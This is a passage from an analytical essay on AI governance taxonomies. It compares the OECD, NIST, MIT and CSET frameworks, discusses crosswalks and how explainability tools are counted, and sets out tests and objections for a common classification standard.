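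Lee and colleagues also suggest a score for compliance with the AI Act, with one point for each of 21 questions. (The printed formula adds up only ten, presumably by mistake.) Every question has equal weight, so a bank whose only failure was having no human oversight of its loan model could score 20, the same as a bank whose only failure was forgetting to register its system. Merging the questions is useful, but the total score is a new measure that needs its own validation.

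### Tables that match frameworks

A crosswalk shows where documents correspond without changing them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST hosts tables that match parts of the framework to other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's AI Verify and Japan's guidelines for business. NIST made the Singaporean table jointly with the agency behind AI Verify. A company that has used AI Verify can look up which parts of NIST's framework cover the same subjects.

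These crosswalks vary in size with the documents they compare, and each goes out of date when either of its documents changes. NIST compared its framework with the EU's AI Act while the Act was still a proposal, and the EU has since passed and amended it.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) went further. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (2025) condenses more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 documents into one framework covering governance, safety, security, privacy, and detection and response. An organisation can work from this one text instead of dozens. Neither NIST nor CSET appears to have published figures on how many organisations use these products.

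In a separate project, CSET and the MIT team matched more than 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents to shared categories of risk, industry and lifecycle stage. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes the latest update. This should help people find rules about a given risk, but they will still need to work out what those rules require.

### How many tools are for explainability?

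Explainability shows how much a count depends on the taxonomy. The OECD catalogue treats it as a separate objective, while NIST groups it with interpretability and puts transparency with accountability. Jobin and colleagues count it as part of transparency.

The OECD's 2021 framework lists eight example tools under transparency, explainability or a joint heading for both. Google's Model Card Toolkit and an IEEE standard are under transparency. Google Cloud's explanation service, IBM's AI Explainability 360 and Microsoft's InterpretML are under explainability. Microsoft's datasheets, IBM's factsheets and the UK data protection regulator's guidance on explaining decisions are under the joint heading.

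NIST's framework distinguishes transparency (what happened in a system), explainability (how the system reached a decision) and interpretability (why it made that decision and what the result means to the user). By these definitions, the three pieces of explanation software and the British guidance belong under "explainable and interpretable". The model cards, datasheets, factsheets and IEEE standard fit better under "accountable and transparent", though the standard could arguably go under both.

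| Way of counting | Heading | Tools, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, separate heading only | explainability | 3 |
| OECD, including the joint heading | explainability; transparency and explainability | 6 |
| NIST's definitions | explainable and interpretable | 4 |
| Jobin and colleagues' principles | transparency | 8 |

Someone who searched Jobin's principles for the heading "explainability" would find none of these tools.

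A crosswalk can convert these labels more safely from narrow to broad than the reverse. Any tool in the OECD's explainability group can go under Jobin's transparency heading. But if a catalogue records only "transparency", that label isn't enough to determine whether a tool belongs under NIST's "accountable and transparent" or "explainable and interpretable". Listing all eight tools under both would produce 16 entries, half of them wrong by the sorting above.

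Using two crosswalks in a row can make classification less accurate, because the first discards information that the second needs. InterpretML could be mapped from the OECD's "explainability" to Jobin's "transparency", and from there to NIST's "accountable and transparent". Each step looks reasonable, but the tool would end up grouped with documentation templates, even though NIST has a more suitable heading.

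The same problem affects the measures that Rismani and colleagues sorted by Jobin's principles, because nobody can use a crosswalk to find how many of the measures counted under transparency concern explainability. Their published data describe what each measure does, so a researcher could relabel them one at a time.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) takes this approach to risks. It used a language model to assign each risk in the MIT repository to a taxonomy from Google DeepMind, instead of converting whole categories. This can keep differences that a category table loses, but it takes more work, and someone still has to check the model's labels.

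A more informative crosswalk would state whether two items are equivalent, one contains the other, or they only overlap. If it states that explainability is part of transparency, readers can tell that the match does not hold in reverse, which they could not tell from the two words side by side. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes a related approach that links vocabularies of AI risk to an existing vocabulary for data privacy. But even a precise link cannot supply information missing from the original label.

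### Four tests for a taxonomy

A useful taxonomy should let people who work independently put the same item in the same category. It should have room for new kinds of system, such as AI agents, and help users find a suitable tool faster. Somebody also has to keep it current, and the proposals do best on this last requirement.

| Proposal | Coders agree | Covers new systems | Faster search | Kept current |
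|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD fields | no published test | includes agent tools, but the 2021 fields have no category for agents | no published test | yes, in the catalogue |
| MIT risks | tested on a simpler question | has a subdomain for multi-agent risks | no published test | yes, four versions by December 2025 |
| MIT responses | no published score | many incident responses needed new categories | no published test | still a draft |
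| Question Bank | no published score | partly; tried on agents | no published test | revised up to 2024 |
| NIST and CSET | no published score | depends on the source documents | no published test | varies by document |

The best available evidence on agreement comes from the study of company documents. Agreement between people on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between a language model and a person ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. This agreement is moderate to good, but deciding whether a passage acknowledges a risk is easier than choosing among 24 subdomains.

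Kuehnert and colleagues borrowed from NIST's list of people involved with AI systems for their role-by-stage matrix, and their two coders agreed closely. That agreement supports the list of roles, but it doesn't show whether two people would match the same passages in a crosswalk.

The MIT repository had 23 subdomains at first, and the team later added one for multi-agent risks, such as collusion between AI systems. There is no separate subdomain for the risk that a single agent moves money without permission. That risk could fall under security, conflicting goals or lack of robustness, depending on the cause. Classifying it by cause may be sensible, but someone interested in agents has to search several subdomains.

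Lee and colleagues wrote 13 questions for assessing an AI agent's components. They traced 11 to the question bank's source frameworks, but found no source for the other two, which cover registering outside tools and checking where those tools came from. People can therefore adapt a merged questionnaire to new systems, but only if someone notices what all the earlier questionnaires left out.

Testing whether a taxonomy speeds up search would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask 60 bank employees to find a tool for explaining loan refusals, give half of them the taxonomy and the other half an ordinary search engine, and have specialists judge the choices without knowing who made them. Speed alone would be a poor measure of success, since someone could quickly choose a tool that gives unstable explanations.

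Maintaining a taxonomy includes keeping its labels stable. In the 2025 version of the MIT paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. On the project's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the two numbers are swapped. A company that linked its controls to the numbers alone could match its fraud checks to weapons development. Maintainers could fix this fairly easily by using permanent identifiers and publishing a list of changes with each version.

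### Objections to a common standard

Critics of standardisation could reasonably worry that it will settle contested ideas too early. All 13 documents behind the MIT response taxonomy discuss risk management, for example, but they differ on what it includes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories could reproduce this confusion. Once regulators and software companies adopted one meaning, changing it would be expensive, even if the people affected by AI had never accepted it.

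Keeping each source's original wording reduces this danger. The MIT risk database does this, so readers can see when two sources mean different things even if both are labelled "privacy". A taxonomy can also record a disagreement without resolving it, for example by listing several definitions of fairness and stating when each applies. This works well for a catalogue, but lawmakers who set a pass mark eventually have to choose among the definitions.

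A standard can also favour the people who write it, because a company that helps define the fields has an advantage in describing its own products. Employees of Microsoft and IBM were two of the three chairs of the OECD's working group, and the group's examples include both companies' tools. Their knowledge was useful, and the group also included unions and universities. Interviewed in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), Kaye accepts that industry should take part but calls for strong outside evaluation and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

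An author's choice of headings can sometimes expose a gap. The Question Bank uses the Australian principles, which list contestability (the ability to challenge a decision) separately, so it shows that its seven sources supplied only four questions on contestability, compared with 57 on accountability. This shortage would have been harder to see under the European scheme, which places redress within accountability. Exposing the shortage does not fill it, however, and more questions about appeals would be more useful to a borrower who has been refused a loan.

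A common taxonomy merely adds another scheme unless people can trace items between it and the others. The MIT repository began partly because there were too many classifications, and it added two. Credo AI then used it to build another. If Credo AI's controls keep their links to the MIT categories, a customer can compare them with other controls built on the same categories.

Some schemes should also stay separate because they classify different things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, some for why an incident happened and others for the harm it caused. Someone investigating a faulty loan model needs to know the cause to repair the model and the harm to compensate borrowers. A single list would have to drop one or mix the two.

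### What common categories cannot supply

Classifying a tool does not make it valid. The OECD's framework does not rate quality, by design, so a sound method and a poor one can have the same labels. Kaye compares using the four-fifths rule outside American hiring to "off-label" use of a drug. A catalogue field for the setting in which researchers tested a tool would help users notice this problem, but someone would have to run the tests first.

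Shared categories also don't give anyone the authority to act. Saeri and colleagues use climate reporting as a model for AI. Companies first reported in inconsistent ways, then a common framework appeared, and governments eventually made reporting compulsory. They cite research showing that listed British companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after a reporting requirement. The comparison supports common reporting, but the reduction followed a legal duty. Companies could also measure emissions in tonnes, while fairness and dignity have no equivalent unit.

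A shared scheme can save time spent searching and copying answers, but not the time needed to investigate a system. In the first trial of the Question Bank, the researchers selected three to five questions for each of the eight principles, or 24 to 40 in total. Each interview lasted 90 minutes, including ten for introductions and closing remarks. At that pace, all 245 questions would take roughly 8 to 14 hours, with up to four project members attending. Assessors could sensibly ask fewer questions about a low-risk system, but someone who understands the system would have to decide which to leave out.
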